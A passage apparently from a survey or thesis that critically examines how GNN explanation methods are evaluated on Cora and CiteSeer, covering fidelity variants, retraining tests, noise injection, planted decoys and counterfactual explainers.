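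GNNExplainer's word masks have an average entropy of 7.27 on Cora and 8.21 on CiteSeer. Entropy is highest when every word has the same score, and that maximum is $\ln 1433 = 7.27$ for Cora's 1,433 words and 8.22 for CiteSeer. Almost nothing in such a mask would stand out to a reader. On Cora, the gradient method's entropy of 4.08 equals that of a mask spread evenly over about 59 words, and Zorro's entropy of 2.69 with the 98% threshold equals that of a mask spread evenly over about 15.

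On Cora, the effective number of papers in an explanation is about five for Zorro and about eight for PGM-Explainer. PGM-Explainer also keeps every word of the papers it selects, so it uses a much larger part of the input to reach an RDT-Fidelity of 0.84 than Zorro uses to reach 0.97.

Entropy does not depend on the order of the scores. Words whose scores differ only slightly can still be in the right order, and Nerini and colleagues found that GNNExplainer ranks features well. Entropy also does not depend on the level of the scores. A mask that gives every word 0.01 has the same entropy as one that gives every word 1, although the first replaces nearly all of the input with noise and the second replaces none of it. RDT-Fidelity gives those two masks nearly opposite ratings, so entropy and RDT-Fidelity together can make an explainer look both unfocused and unfaithful just because of the scale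 of its output.

### Are random words realistic?

*BAGEL*, which also uses RDT-Fidelity, states that drawing values from the data keeps the altered inputs in the same distribution as the original ones. This is true of each word separately, but not of whole papers. Suppose "hidden" and "markov" each occur in 10% of papers, and always together. Drawing them independently would give 18% of the random papers one word without the other, which never happens in the data. Real neighbours also tend to share vocabulary, while the random papers share only the overall word frequencies.

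Another option is to copy complete word lists from randomly chosen papers. This would keep the combinations of words within a paper, but neighbouring papers would still have unrelated word lists. It also cannot fully solve the problem for Zorro, because Zorro fixes a few of a paper's words and has to fill in the rest of the list.

Funke and colleagues have a better argument for random values. If part of the input is irrelevant, its value should not matter, and a single replacement value cannot test that. They add that zero may be impossible or have a special meaning in some datasets. This point is weak for Cora and CiteSeer, where zero just means that a paper lacks a word, and most papers lack most words. RDT-Fidelity therefore does not make the inputs realistic on these graphs, but it is useful, mainly because it tries many replacements.

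### Training again on the selected words

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train a new model on the reduced data. ROAR (remove and retrain), a test from image classification, removes the pixels that an explainer ranks highest, retrains the model, and measures how far accuracy falls. Funke and colleagues adapted ROAR to Cora but kept the top words instead of removing them. They explained the GCN's prediction for every training paper, added up the word masks, and retrained a GCN on only the 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 words with the highest totals. They repeated each retraining 20 times, and the results varied by less than 0.001.

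The GCN reached an accuracy of 0.72 with Zorro's top ten words. With the top 100, it came within 0.01 of the 0.79 it reached with the full vocabulary. The gradient methods did better than GNNExplainer, probably because GNNExplainer's masks are nearly uniform, and so is their sum. PGM-Explainer selects no words, so it could not be included in the comparison.

The new GCN is trained only on the reduced vocabulary, so its test inputs resemble its training data. But its weights differ from the original GCN's, so it can rely on different words. Suppose the original GCN recognises papers on neural networks by the word "neuron" and ignores "backpropagation", which occurs in the same papers. An explainer that wrongly picks "backpropagation" would score just as well, because the new GCN learns to use that word instead. The accuracy shows that the chosen words contain enough information about the topics,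 which depends on Cora as much as on the original model.

Removing words and retraining has the opposite weakness, since a correct explanation can easily fail this test on data as redundant as Cora's. If an explainer correctly picks "neuron" and the researcher deletes that word, the retrained model relies on "backpropagation" instead and accuracy hardly changes.

Simple baselines would help to separate the explainer's contribution from the data's. In *GRAFT*'s comparison on Cora, 20 words picked by frequency did almost as well as 20 chosen by an explanation method, so the ten most frequent words might also do well after retraining. The test also scores one list for the whole graph by its accuracy on the true topics. An explainer could find excellent words for Cora in general and still pick the wrong ones for a particular paper, especially one that the model mislabels.

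*Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (2026) compares a trained model's accuracy on cut-down graphs with its accuracy after retraining on them. The graphs, ACM and DBLP, resemble citation graphs but have several types of node. An attention-based model stayed close to its original accuracy on both graphs, with or without retraining. A GCN-style version lost accuracy steadily on ACM as the experimenters removed more nodes, and retraining recovered much of the loss. This fits the idea that unfamiliar structure caused the drop, but the retrained model may also have learned to rely on different evidence.

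### Fine-tuning as edges disappear

GInX-Eval stays closer to the original model by training it a little further instead of starting again. An explainer first ranks the edges in every graph. Amara and colleagues then delete the top 10% from the training and test graphs, fine-tune the model on the reduced training graphs, and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. If $t$ is the deleted share, the score is

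$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{TestAcc}(t)$$

A high score means that the deleted edges held information the model could not find elsewhere. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to early losses of accuracy:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1 - t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t + 0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big)$$

If deleting the first 10% of the edges lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%, and accuracy then stays at 60%, EdgeRank is 0.20. If accuracy stays at 80% until 80% of the edges are deleted, then falls to 60% by 90% deletion, EdgeRank is 0.04.

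They checked the procedure on artificial graphs that contain either houses or grids. They compared three rankings of the edges: a correct one that put the house or grid edges first, a reversed one that put them last, and a random one. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell under all three, even while only irrelevant edges were being deleted. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply after the first 10% of edges were deleted under the correct ranking, and did not fall under the reversed one. This is the clearest demonstration that inputs unlike the training data can distort a deletion test, and that fine-tuning can correct for them.

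Amara and colleagues then compared explainers on six datasets for classifying whole graphs. They concluded that Grad-CAM (a form of class activation mapping), integrated gradients, Occlusion and several other methods were no better than random, while GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did well. On ordinary fidelity, the gradient methods and Occlusion had scored higher than GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer.

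The comparison with random edges is weak evidence that an explainer is useless, though a result below random is still a bad sign. On every dataset with a planted answer except Benzene, deleting random edges hurt the model about as much as deleting the correct ones, so the test barely separates the two. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges are so strongly correlated that removing a few of them at random spoils the rest.

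Nobody has shown how GInX-Eval would work on Cora or CiteSeer. In a molecule dataset, each molecule is a separate graph, so deleting an edge from one doesn't affect the others, whereas all of Cora's papers share one graph. A citation can matter for one paper and be irrelevant to its neighbour, and deleting it affects both. A researcher would have to cut out each paper's neighbourhood and treat it as a separate graph, or merge thousands of edge rankings, one per paper, into a single ranking.

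The possible range of scores is also narrow. With every link removed, a GCN can use only the words in each paper, so based on Kipf and Welling's accuracies on Cora, GInX could rise only from 0.19 to about 0.45. The computation needed for fine-tuning is another obstacle, and Amara and colleagues propose their method as a check on other measures, not for routine use.

### Deleting only a little at a time

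Zheng and colleagues leave the model alone and make the deletions smaller. Their robust fidelity removes a random part of the explanation, or a random part of everything else, and averages the change in probability over many draws. Let $E_\alpha$ be an operation that picks each edge independently with probability $\alpha$. For a graph $G$ and explanation $S$, where $P_G(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$ on graph $G$,

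$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[P_G(y) - P_{G - E_{\alpha_1}(S)}(y)\big]$$

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[P_G(y) - P_{S + E_{\alpha_2}(G - S)}(y)\big]$$

Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary probability versions of fidelity+ and fidelity−. If $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, no edges are removed, so every explanation scores zero. Zheng and colleagues chose 0.1 and 0.9, which gives each edge eligible for removal a 10% chance of being removed, and averaged the scores over 50 draws.

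To test the scores, they damaged planted answers by removing correct edges and adding wrong ones, then checked whether the scores got worse as the damage increased. For a GCN, the table shows the rank correlation between each score and the amount of damage. The ideal correlation is −1 for fidelity+ and 1 for fidelity−. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are artificial graphs for node classification, and the other two datasets are for classifying whole graphs.

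| Dataset | Ordinary fidelity+ | Robust fidelity+ | Ordinary fidelity− | Robust fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |

The improvement is large, but it depends on the settings. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for robust fidelity+ has the wrong sign once $\alpha_1$ exceeds 0.2. The method is also slower, taking 13.3 seconds instead of 1.1 on Tree-Cycles and 302 instead of 57 on MUTAG.

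With a GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions of fidelity+ ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this dataset, yet it labelled 97% of the test nodes correctly. It may instead have learned a rule that does not use the planted grids, in which case they are the wrong standard for judging explanations of its predictions.

Robust fidelity has another difficulty on sparse graphs. If an explanation on Cora has four edges, there is a 66% chance that a draw deletes none of them, so about two-thirds of the draws only rerun the original input. When a draw does delete something, it is usually a single edge. For small $\alpha_1$, the score is therefore roughly

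$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} \approx \alpha_1 \sum_{e \in S} \big[P_G(y) - P_{G - e}(y)\big]$$

which adds up the effects of removing each edge alone and largely ignores what they do together.

Robust fidelity can miss important links, as in the earlier model that needs two of a paper's four "chromosome" neighbours. Any three of the four links get a perfect ordinary fidelity+, but robust fidelity removes all three in only one draw in a thousand. If the model's probability drops from 1 to 0 when the prediction changes, the expected score is 0.001, and 50 draws will nearly always give zero. The redundant same-topic neighbours in Cora and CiteSeer could often cause this. Zheng and colleagues did not test their scores on either graph, and any such test should first check whether the scores are large enough to compare.

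### Giving the test to another model

Later methods combine these ideas. Di Mauro and colleagues list F-Fidelity, a 2025 successor to robust fidelity, among the approaches that randomise or fine-tune the evaluation. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) describes a separate evaluator, a GNN trained on graphs with randomly missing edges so that it learns to handle reduced inputs. Its own version drops distant edges more often than nearby ones, because explanations usually keep the nearby ones. It is designed for predicting missing links in knowledge graphs, but the same training would be easy to set up on Cora. The drawback is that the evaluator may rely on different papers and words than the model being explained.

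*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* moves even further from the original model. It uses an explainer's output to train a new GNN, penalizing sensitivity to nodes outside the explanation, and deliberately tests this GNN on graphs that differ from the training data, such as molecules in another weight range. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage gain over a GNN trained without the explanations. For example, an improvement in balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66 gives a score of 10%.

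The experiments covered 11,200 combinations of models and settings on artificial and molecular graphs. A high score suggests that the explainer found lasting causes of the labels, which is useful to a chemist, but the score can be misleading about the trained model. If a network has learned to classify graphs by counting links, as Fontanesi and colleagues' echo state network apparently had, an explainer that correctly identifies this shortcut will lead the new GNN to use it too. The new GNN will then fail when the number of links no longer matches the label, and the explainer will get a low score even though it explained the original network correctly.

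## Can a known answer be planted in a real citation graph?

Cora does not include correct explanations for predictions, but researchers can edit the graph so that they know part of the answer. They can add words or papers that carry no information and count how often explainers report them, or add links that change a prediction and check whether explainers find those links. Both methods keep most of the real words and citations, which wholly artificial graphs lack. Researchers also retrain the model on the edited data, so its training data includes the additions.

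### Adding words that mean nothing

In *GraphLIME*, Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020) tested explainers with meaningless words on Cora and PubMed. Their own explainer, GraphLIME, returns a list of words. It extends LIME, a general-purpose method that makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. GraphLIME instead uses the unaltered papers within two steps of the target, recording each paper's words and the GNN's output for it. It then looks for words whose presence varies with the output across those papers.

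To do this, GraphLIME builds a table $\bar{L}$ of how similar the GNN's outputs are for each pair of papers, and a table $\bar{K}^{(k)}$ of how similar the same pairs are on word $k$. It then tries to reproduce the first table as a weighted sum of the word tables:

$$\min_{\beta \geq 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|\bar{L} - \sum_k \beta_k \bar{K}^{(k)}\Big\|^2 + \rho \sum_k \beta_k$$

The weight $\beta_k$ is the importance of word $k$, and the penalty $\rho$ pushes most weights to zero. If "chromosome" occurs in exactly the neighbours that the GNN assigns to Genetic Algorithms, its table resembles $\bar{L}$, so it gets a large weight. If two words always occur together, one of them tends to get a weight of zero because it adds no information.

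The method has little data in each neighbourhood of these graphs. The median Cora neighbourhood has 19 papers, while the vocabulary has 1,433 words, so some words will match the GNN's outputs by chance. If the GNN assigns all 19 papers to the same topic with similar confidence, its outputs hardly vary, which leaves little for the method to match words against.

For the noise test, Huang and colleagues added ten random features to every paper. They trained either a graph attention network or GraphSAGE, another kind of GNN, and required a test accuracy above 80%. They then explained 200 test papers and counted how many of the added features appeared in each explanation. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer picked almost none. LIME and a procedure that chose features at random both usually picked between one and four. A greedy method, which removes the most influential features until the prediction changes,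 did only slightly better than LIME.

Random choice should have looked nearly perfect, because ten words drawn at random from 1,443 would include none of the ten noisy ones about 93% of the time. Huang and colleagues don't say how many features each explanation contained in this test. Their random procedure must have selected far more than ten, or drawn them from a much smaller set, such as the features with non-zero values. Without knowing which, readers can't easily judge how impressive a count near zero is.

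Huang and colleagues used ten noisy features again in another experiment, but with the opposite assumption, that the noise would mislead the models. They trained pairs of models whose test accuracies differed by more than five percentage points, and predicted that the better model would have fewer noisy features in its explanations. GraphLIME identified the better model more reliably than LIME and GNNExplainer, which were only slightly better than guessing. But if a GNN can learn to rely on noisy features in this experiment, it may also have done so in the first one, where they counted every noisy feature in an explanation as an error.

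In a third experiment, Huang and colleagues marked a random 30% of the real features as untrustworthy and labeled a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. They tested whether a simulated user could identify trustworthy predictions from ten-feature explanations. On Cora with GraphSAGE, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95.3% with GraphLIME's explanations, 89.3% with LIME's, and 77.6% with GNNExplainer's.

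However, the simulated user followed a different rule for GNNExplainer. With GraphLIME and LIME, the user rejected a prediction only if removing the untrustworthy features changed the output of a simple approximate model. With GNNExplainer, the user rejected it if even one such feature appeared in the explanation. This rule is much stricter, since ten features chosen at random would avoid all the untrustworthy ones less than 3% of the time. GNNExplainer's lower score may therefore be due to the rule rather than its explanations.

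### More noise, and noisy papers

Duval and Malliaros (2021) ran a larger version of the noise test in *GraphSVX*. Their explainer, also called GraphSVX, treats the target paper's words and the other papers in its neighbourhood as players in a Shapley calculation. It tries many combinations of these players, setting each omitted word to its average value and cutting the links of each omitted paper. It then fits a weighted linear regression to the GNN's outputs, and the coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

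The GraphSVX paper added 287 noisy words to Cora, 20% of the original vocabulary, and placed each at random in 1.3% of papers, roughly as often as a typical real word occurs. It then retrained the GNNs and explained 50 test predictions. Ten words drawn at random from this larger vocabulary would include 1.7 noisy ones on average, so a count near zero is stronger evidence that an explainer ignores noise than it would be with only ten noisy features. GraphSVX's explanations included close to zero noisy words, generally fewer than those of GNNExplainer, GraphLIME, LIME and SHAP, a widely used Shapley method for non-graph data.

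In a separate version of Cora, they added 541 noisy papers, again 20% of the original number. They gave these papers random words and linked each one to each existing paper with a probability of 0.003. Only GNNExplainer, the greedy method and random choice could be compared with GraphSVX, because the other methods don't select papers. GraphSVX included almost no noisy papers in its explanations, and GNNExplainer did nearly as well.

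Duval and Malliaros chose settings with enough noise to separate good explainers from bad ones. They report that the amount of noise, the number of links and the length of the explanations all significantly affected the scores. They say that changing the settings affected all the explainers consistently, so the ranking may depend less on the settings than the counts do. They also found that noisy words were easier to spot when GraphSVX judged each word across the whole neighbourhood instead of only in the target paper.

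### Does the model ignore the noise?

A noisy word in an explanation is a mistake only if the model didn't use it. Duval and Malliaros first cite accuracy as evidence that their models didn't use the noisy words. On the original Cora, their GCN and their graph attention network both labelled 86% of test papers correctly, with or without the noisy words. The noise therefore did little harm overall, but it could still have influenced the 50 predictions they explained. A GNN can also use random words to memorise its training labels. The GCN's training accuracy rose from 91% to 92% when the noise was added, though a change that small may be chance.

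The assumption is weaker for noisy papers. The GCN's test accuracy fell from 86% to 84% with these papers added. A GCN cannot single out a noisy neighbour, because it applies the same weight matrix to every paper and adjusts only for the number of links. The noisy papers also contain words from Cora's vocabulary, and those words affect the GCN's predictions wherever they occur.

In the four-paper chain from earlier, suppose C is a noisy paper that received the word "chromosome" by chance, and the model assigns A to Genetic Algorithms only because both B and C contain that word. An explainer would be right to include C in its explanation, but the noise test would count C as an error.

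The noisy papers also changed the graph out of proportion to their number. Each has about eight links, twice the Cora average, so a real paper gains 1.6 noisy neighbours on average alongside its 3.9 real ones. Each noisy neighbour links to about eight other papers chosen at random, which puts those papers within two steps of the target. An explainer could pick one of these unrelated papers without being penalised, because the test counts only the noisy papers.

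A graph attention network can give less weight to neighbours that don't help, so Duval and Malliaros checked its attention weights. The average was 0.11 for noisy papers and 0.15 for the others, which they take as support for their assumption. But 0.11 is nearly three-quarters of 0.15, so the network still took in a good deal of information from the noisy papers.

The gap may come from the number of neighbours rather than from learning. A paper's attention weights over itself and its neighbours add up to one, so the average weight is smaller for papers with more neighbours. A noisy paper has about eight neighbours, so equal attention over nine nodes, including itself, would give each a weight of 0.11. A real paper has about 5.5 neighbours after the additions, so equal attention over 6.5 nodes would give each 0.15. These rough figures match the reported ones exactly, even though they assume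 that attention doesn't depend on the papers' content.

This explanation works only if Duval and Malliaros averaged the weights that each paper gives out, and their description doesn't make clear whether they did. If they averaged the weights each paper receives, the gap is better, though still incomplete, evidence that the network favoured real papers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Interpretations* (2024) found that averaging attention weights over layers is not enough to interpret how a graph attention network behaves. It proposes calculating each edge's contribution from all the routes by which information reaches the target.

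As a simpler check, a researcher could blank the noisy words or remove the noisy papers after training, then rerun the model on each of the 50 targets. If the topic probabilities for a target hardly move, the model made little use of the noise as a whole, and an explainer that ranks the noise highly is probably wrong. The researcher should drop targets whose probabilities move more from the test.

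### Why avoiding noise is not enough

Even with that check, a good score rules out only one kind of error. Duval and Malliaros acknowledge that they check only that an explainer "does not provide a bad" explanation. Suppose an explainer returns the ten most common words in Cora for every paper, whatever the model predicts. It would get a perfect score, because those words are all more common than the noisy ones. An explainer that picks real neighbours at random would also get a perfect score for avoiding noisy papers.

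The results also vary between datasets. *HiSE* (2026) repeated the noisy-feature test on graphs with several types of node, using models with a test accuracy above 85%. The researchers counted the noisy features among the top 10 or 20 for each of 200 test nodes, and repeated this ten times. GNNExplainer, which had picked almost no noise in Huang and colleagues' test, often picked more than random choice. GraphLIME and Zorro were only slightly better than random.

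The newer test used different graphs and different GNNs, so it doesn't overturn the results on Cora. But it shows that an explainer's resistance to noise can vary with the setup. Funke and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's word masks on Cora are nearly uniform, so small differences in scores determine how the words rank. Those differences could easily favour real words in one setup and noisy ones in another.

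### Copying pieces of Cora

*Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2021) planted a different kind of answer. The researchers sampled small pieces of Cora, made slightly altered copies of them, and attached the pieces to another part of Cora with random links. The resulting graph, Syn-Cora, has 1,677 papers, 4,610 links and Cora's usual 1,433 words. Because the researchers made the copies, they know which papers are near-duplicates and which links correspond.

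Syn-Cora was built to test a GNN that labels a paper by finding the most similar labelled papers and presents those as its explanation. The copies are a sensible answer key for that model, but not for an ordinary GCN, which doesn't look up similar papers when it makes a prediction. A copy elsewhere in the graph can also be outside the target's neighbourhood. Syn-Cora has more realistic words than a graph of planted houses, but its answer key still describes the data, not what a particular GCN used.

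### Adding links that correct a mistake

*BAGEL* planted a cause instead, in both Cora and CiteSeer. The researchers trained a GNN and collected papers that it misclassified. They gave each of these papers ten new links, called decoys, to training papers from its correct class. They then retrained the model on the edited graph and kept only the papers that it now classified correctly. They argue that the switch to the correct class is evidence that the model used the decoys, so an explanation of the new prediction should include them.

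This deals with the main weakness of planted houses, which is that the model may never have used them. Unlike a noise test, it also gives an explainer something definite to find. The table shows how many papers switched.

| Model | Cora, misclassified | Cora, then corrected | CiteSeer, misclassified | CiteSeer, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 88 | 79 | 329 | 229 |
| Graph attention network | 86 | 85 | 311 | 301 |
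| APPNP | 73 | 70 | 280 | 252 |
| GIN | 6 | 6 | 56 | 56 |

The decoys had a good chance of working in a GCN. A Cora paper has about four neighbours, so after the additions the GCN's sum for that paper covers 15 papers (itself, the four neighbours and the ten decoys). If they all have similar numbers of links, the decoys supply two-thirds of the total. Even so, 100 of the 329 misclassified CiteSeer papers were still misclassified after the additions. The papers left in the test are those whose predictions were easier to change, and they may not be typical.

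A corrected prediction is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers changed both the model and the graph. Any retraining would probably change the predictions for some papers near the boundary between two topics. Retraining on the original graph as a control would show how many corrections happen without decoys, but *BAGEL* reports no such count.

The GIN's results suggest that this matters. For this experiment, the researchers trained on every paper outside the validation and test sets, or 1,208 papers on Cora. A GIN that misclassified only six of Cora's 1,000 test papers would be 99.4% accurate, far above what GNNs normally achieve there. The misclassified papers therefore probably came from the training set, where a GIN can fit nearly every label. If so, the retraining data included the correct topics of the papers whose corrections were supposed to show the decoys' influence.

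The decoys also seem to have been added all at once. For the GCN, this added 880 links to Cora, a sixth of the original number, and 3,290 to CiteSeer, which originally had only 4,552. The neighbourhoods grew accordingly, to roughly 108 papers for the GCN on Cora but only about 39 for the GIN, where just six papers needed correcting. On CiteSeer in particular, a paper's prediction may have changed because of links added for other papers, or because the model learned from a much more homophilic graph.

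A researcher could settle most of this by removing one paper's ten decoys and running the model again with the retrained weights fixed. If the paper's old, wrong prediction returns, the decoys were necessary for the new one. Otherwise, the paper should not be in the test.

### How well explainers found the decoys

The researchers took the 20 highest-scoring papers from each explainer that gives graded scores. Precision is the share of returned papers that were decoys, and recall is the share of the ten decoys that the explainer returned. The table gives the results for the GCN. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several slightly altered copies of the input.

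| Explainer | Cora, precision | Cora, recall | CiteSeer, precision | CiteSeer, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Zorro | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Gradient | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × input | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

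GNNExplainer's precision of 0.42 on Cora is close to the maximum of 0.5, because each explanation contains 20 papers and there are only ten decoys to find. It found 8.4 of them on average. When an explainer returns 20 papers, recall is always twice the precision, apart from rounding, so the two columns give the same information.

Zorro sets its own explanation size, so its scores aren't directly comparable. Its explanations averaged 45 papers on Cora and 36 on CiteSeer. At 45 papers, even an explanation that included every correct paper would have a precision of only 0.22.

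*BAGEL* has no random baseline for this test, but its appendix has enough data to estimate one. When the researchers kept every paper with an above-average score, GNNExplainer returned nearly the whole neighbourhood and had a precision of 0.11 on Cora, so roughly 11% of the papers in a neighbourhood were decoys. Twenty papers picked at random would have the same precision on average, and a recall of about 0.22. PGM-Explainer has exactly these scores on Cora, and SmoothGrad's are barely higher.

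The gradient methods' scores on CiteSeer are far below chance. A random ranking would find about two of the ten decoys in each explanation, while gradient × input found fewer than one for every two explanations. Something must be pushing the decoys down its ranking. A general weakness of gradients can't fully account for this, because the same method found half the decoys when the model was a graph attention network. *BAGEL* doesn't explain the difference.

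### A rule that ignores the model

All ten decoys are direct neighbours of the target paper, so a rule that returns every direct neighbour would find them all without consulting the model. *BAGEL* didn't test this rule, but the neighbour counts give an estimate of how it would score. A Cora paper has about four neighbours originally and about 14 after the decoys are added, so the rule's recall would be 1.00 and its precision about 10/14, or 0.71. On CiteSeer, where papers originally have about 2.7 neighbours, the precision would be about 0.79.

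| Cora | Papers returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours (estimate) | 14 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Direct neighbours plus six others (estimate) | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer with the GCN | 20 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Random papers (estimate) | 20 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

These estimates use the average number of links in the original graph. Misclassified papers may have fewer links than average, which would raise the rule's precision, or they may have gained links as other papers' decoys, which would lower it. But if the rule can return 20 papers, its recall is perfect for any paper with up to 20 neighbours, and it would beat every explainer in the table without using any information about the GCN.

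GNNExplainer may therefore have done well largely because it favours nearby papers. *BAGEL* reports that GNNExplainer's results improved a lot as the explanation grew to 15 papers and got worse after that, since by then it had found the decoys. A rule that listed direct neighbours first would do the same, because it would run out of them at about 14. This doesn't prove that GNNExplainer works like that, but its first place here is therefore weak evidence against the tests in which its edge rankings did about as well as random ones.

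High recall may not be the right goal. If four of the ten decoys are enough to correct a paper's prediction, an explainer that looks for the smallest sufficient set could correctly return only those four. Its recall would be 0.40, less than half of GNNExplainer's, because the decoys are redundant in the same way as the four "chromosome" neighbours.

A better version of the test would prevent an explainer from identifying the decoys by distance alone. A researcher could add ten links to papers with blank word lists alongside the ten decoys, then retrain the model. Both groups would be direct neighbours, but only the decoys would supply words that support the correct topic. An explainer that selects papers by distance would pick as many blank papers as decoys, while one that follows the model's use of words should pick more decoys. Limiting explanations to ten papers would also make a precision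 of 1.00 possible.

### What has followed since

Few researchers seem to have planted causes in citation graphs. The 2026 test in *HiSE* used noise instead. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, also from 2026, compares explainers that can both add and remove edges. It finds that none was consistently best across its measures, which included validity, explanation size and closeness to motifs, and calls for more standardised benchmarks. One useful benchmark would be a standard set of decoys for Cora and CiteSeer, with the trained models included.

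*BAGEL* itself advises using the decoy test "with care", because additions that change a model's decision aren't always easy to find. It suggests borrowing from adversarial attacks, which search for edits that make a GNN change its prediction. Some attacks leave the trained model unchanged, so using them would avoid the confusion caused by retraining but bring back the risk of unfamiliar inputs.

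With a fixed model, though, the researcher can keep the edit very small. If adding one link changes a GCN's prediction, removing that link must change it back. An explanation of the new prediction that leaves out the link has therefore missed something the prediction depended on. *BAGEL* uses ten links and a retrained model, so it doesn't allow such a firm conclusion about any single decoy.

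## Does changing the prediction prove the explanation right?

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a paper's links or words that makes the model choose another topic. It supports statements such as "without the link to paper B, the model would have assigned paper A to Neural Networks". Anyone with the trained model can check that statement by making the edit and running the model once. The check needs no ground-truth explanation, because the statement is only about the model's output for the edited input.

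Running the classifier once on the edited graph shows whether the edit changes the prediction, but not whether a smaller edit would too. If an explainer deletes three of the 20 links in a neighbourhood, ruling out every smaller deletion takes 210 more runs, one for each single link and each pair. Additions are harder to check because a Cora paper could gain a link to any of about 2,700 other papers, and there are about 3.7 million ways to add two. Explainers therefore search for small edits, usually without proof that the result is the smallest.

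Researchers mainly report validity and edit size. Validity is the share of predictions that the edits change. When the edit deletes the explanation, this is the same as fidelity+ for the model's prediction. Edit size is the number of links or words changed. Researchers usually average it over successful edits only, so an explainer that succeeds on few papers may have a small average because the predictions for those papers were easy to change.

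### How CF-GNNExplainer searches

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, introduced a search that only deletes links. It gives each link in the neighbourhood a number, initially 1, and passes it through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The link stays if the result is at least 0.5. Since the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, every link stays at first. The search then adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to reduce

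$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$$

The second term counts the deleted links, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for each one. While the prediction is unchanged, the first term is the logarithm of the original topic's probability, so the search favours deletions that lower that probability. Once the prediction changes, the first term becomes zero and only the penalty for deletions remains, so the search tends to restore links. In the main tests, the search took 500 steps and kept the smallest edit that had changed the prediction. The GNN's weights stay fixed, and the target paper always keeps its own words.

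Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three artificial graphs with planted patterns. It changed 79%, 93% and 61% of predictions, deleting fewer than three links on average. For nodes in a planted pattern, at least 94% of the explanations deleted only links inside the pattern.

High validity is easy to reach if edits can be large. The random baseline did better on validity, changing every prediction on all three graphs, but on BA-Shapes it deleted 503 links on average, and only 17% of its explanations stayed inside the planted pattern.

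### Adding links and changing words

On a homophilic graph, deleting links often cannot change a prediction. Suppose a paper's own words add 1 to the predicted topic's score, each of its four neighbours adds 1, and the prediction changes if the total falls below zero. Deleting all four links still leaves a total of 1. Adding links to three papers that each subtract 2 lowers the total from 5 to −1. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this argument for a simplified model in which each neighbour's contribution doesn't depend on the number of links. A GCN rescales contributions when links change, so the proof doesn't apply to it exactly.

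They also ran CF-GNNExplainer on a two-layer GCN trained on Cora. It found a deletion that changed the prediction for only 54 of 280 correctly classified papers and 76 of 220 misclassified ones. They present the other papers as having no explanation by deletion, but a gradient search can miss deletions that would change the prediction. For papers with the smallest neighbourhoods, trying every combination of deletions would show whether any of them does.

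CF-GNNExplainer cannot add links because it multiplies its mask by the table of existing links, so a missing link, stored as zero, stays zero. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) introduced XPlore, which removes this restriction by starting with a copy of the link table and letting the search raise or lower any entry. The same search can also change features.

Changing words raises a similar problem. XPlore and CF-GNNFeatures, one of the two explainers used in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models*, both multiply each feature by an adjustable number. On Cora, multiplication can remove a word but cannot add one, because an absent word is recorded as zero. Without a cut-off, it can also give a word a value such as 0.4, which no real paper could have.

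Zhang and colleagues' method, ATEX-CF, uses an adversarial attack method called GOttack to find candidate links to add, and treats the existing links nearby as candidates for deletion. It gives each candidate a number between −1 and 1, then adds links with values above 0.5 and deletes those with values below −0.5, up to a limit of five changes. Finally, it drops any change that isn't needed to produce the new prediction.

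### Results on the citation graphs

Zhang and colleagues compared ten methods on Cora, using a GCN and allowing at most five changed links. The table shows eight of the methods. Nettack is another attack method.

| Method | Can add links | Predictions changed | Average links changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATEX-CF | Yes | 72% | 1.6 |
| C2Explainer | Yes | 61% | 2.0 |
| Nettack | Yes | 53% | 5.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | No | 49% | 1.7 |
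| CF² | No | 40% | 2.7 |
| GNNExplainer | No | 22% | 2.6 |
| INDUCE | Yes | 17% | 2.7 |
| PGExplainer | No | 14% | 2.4 |

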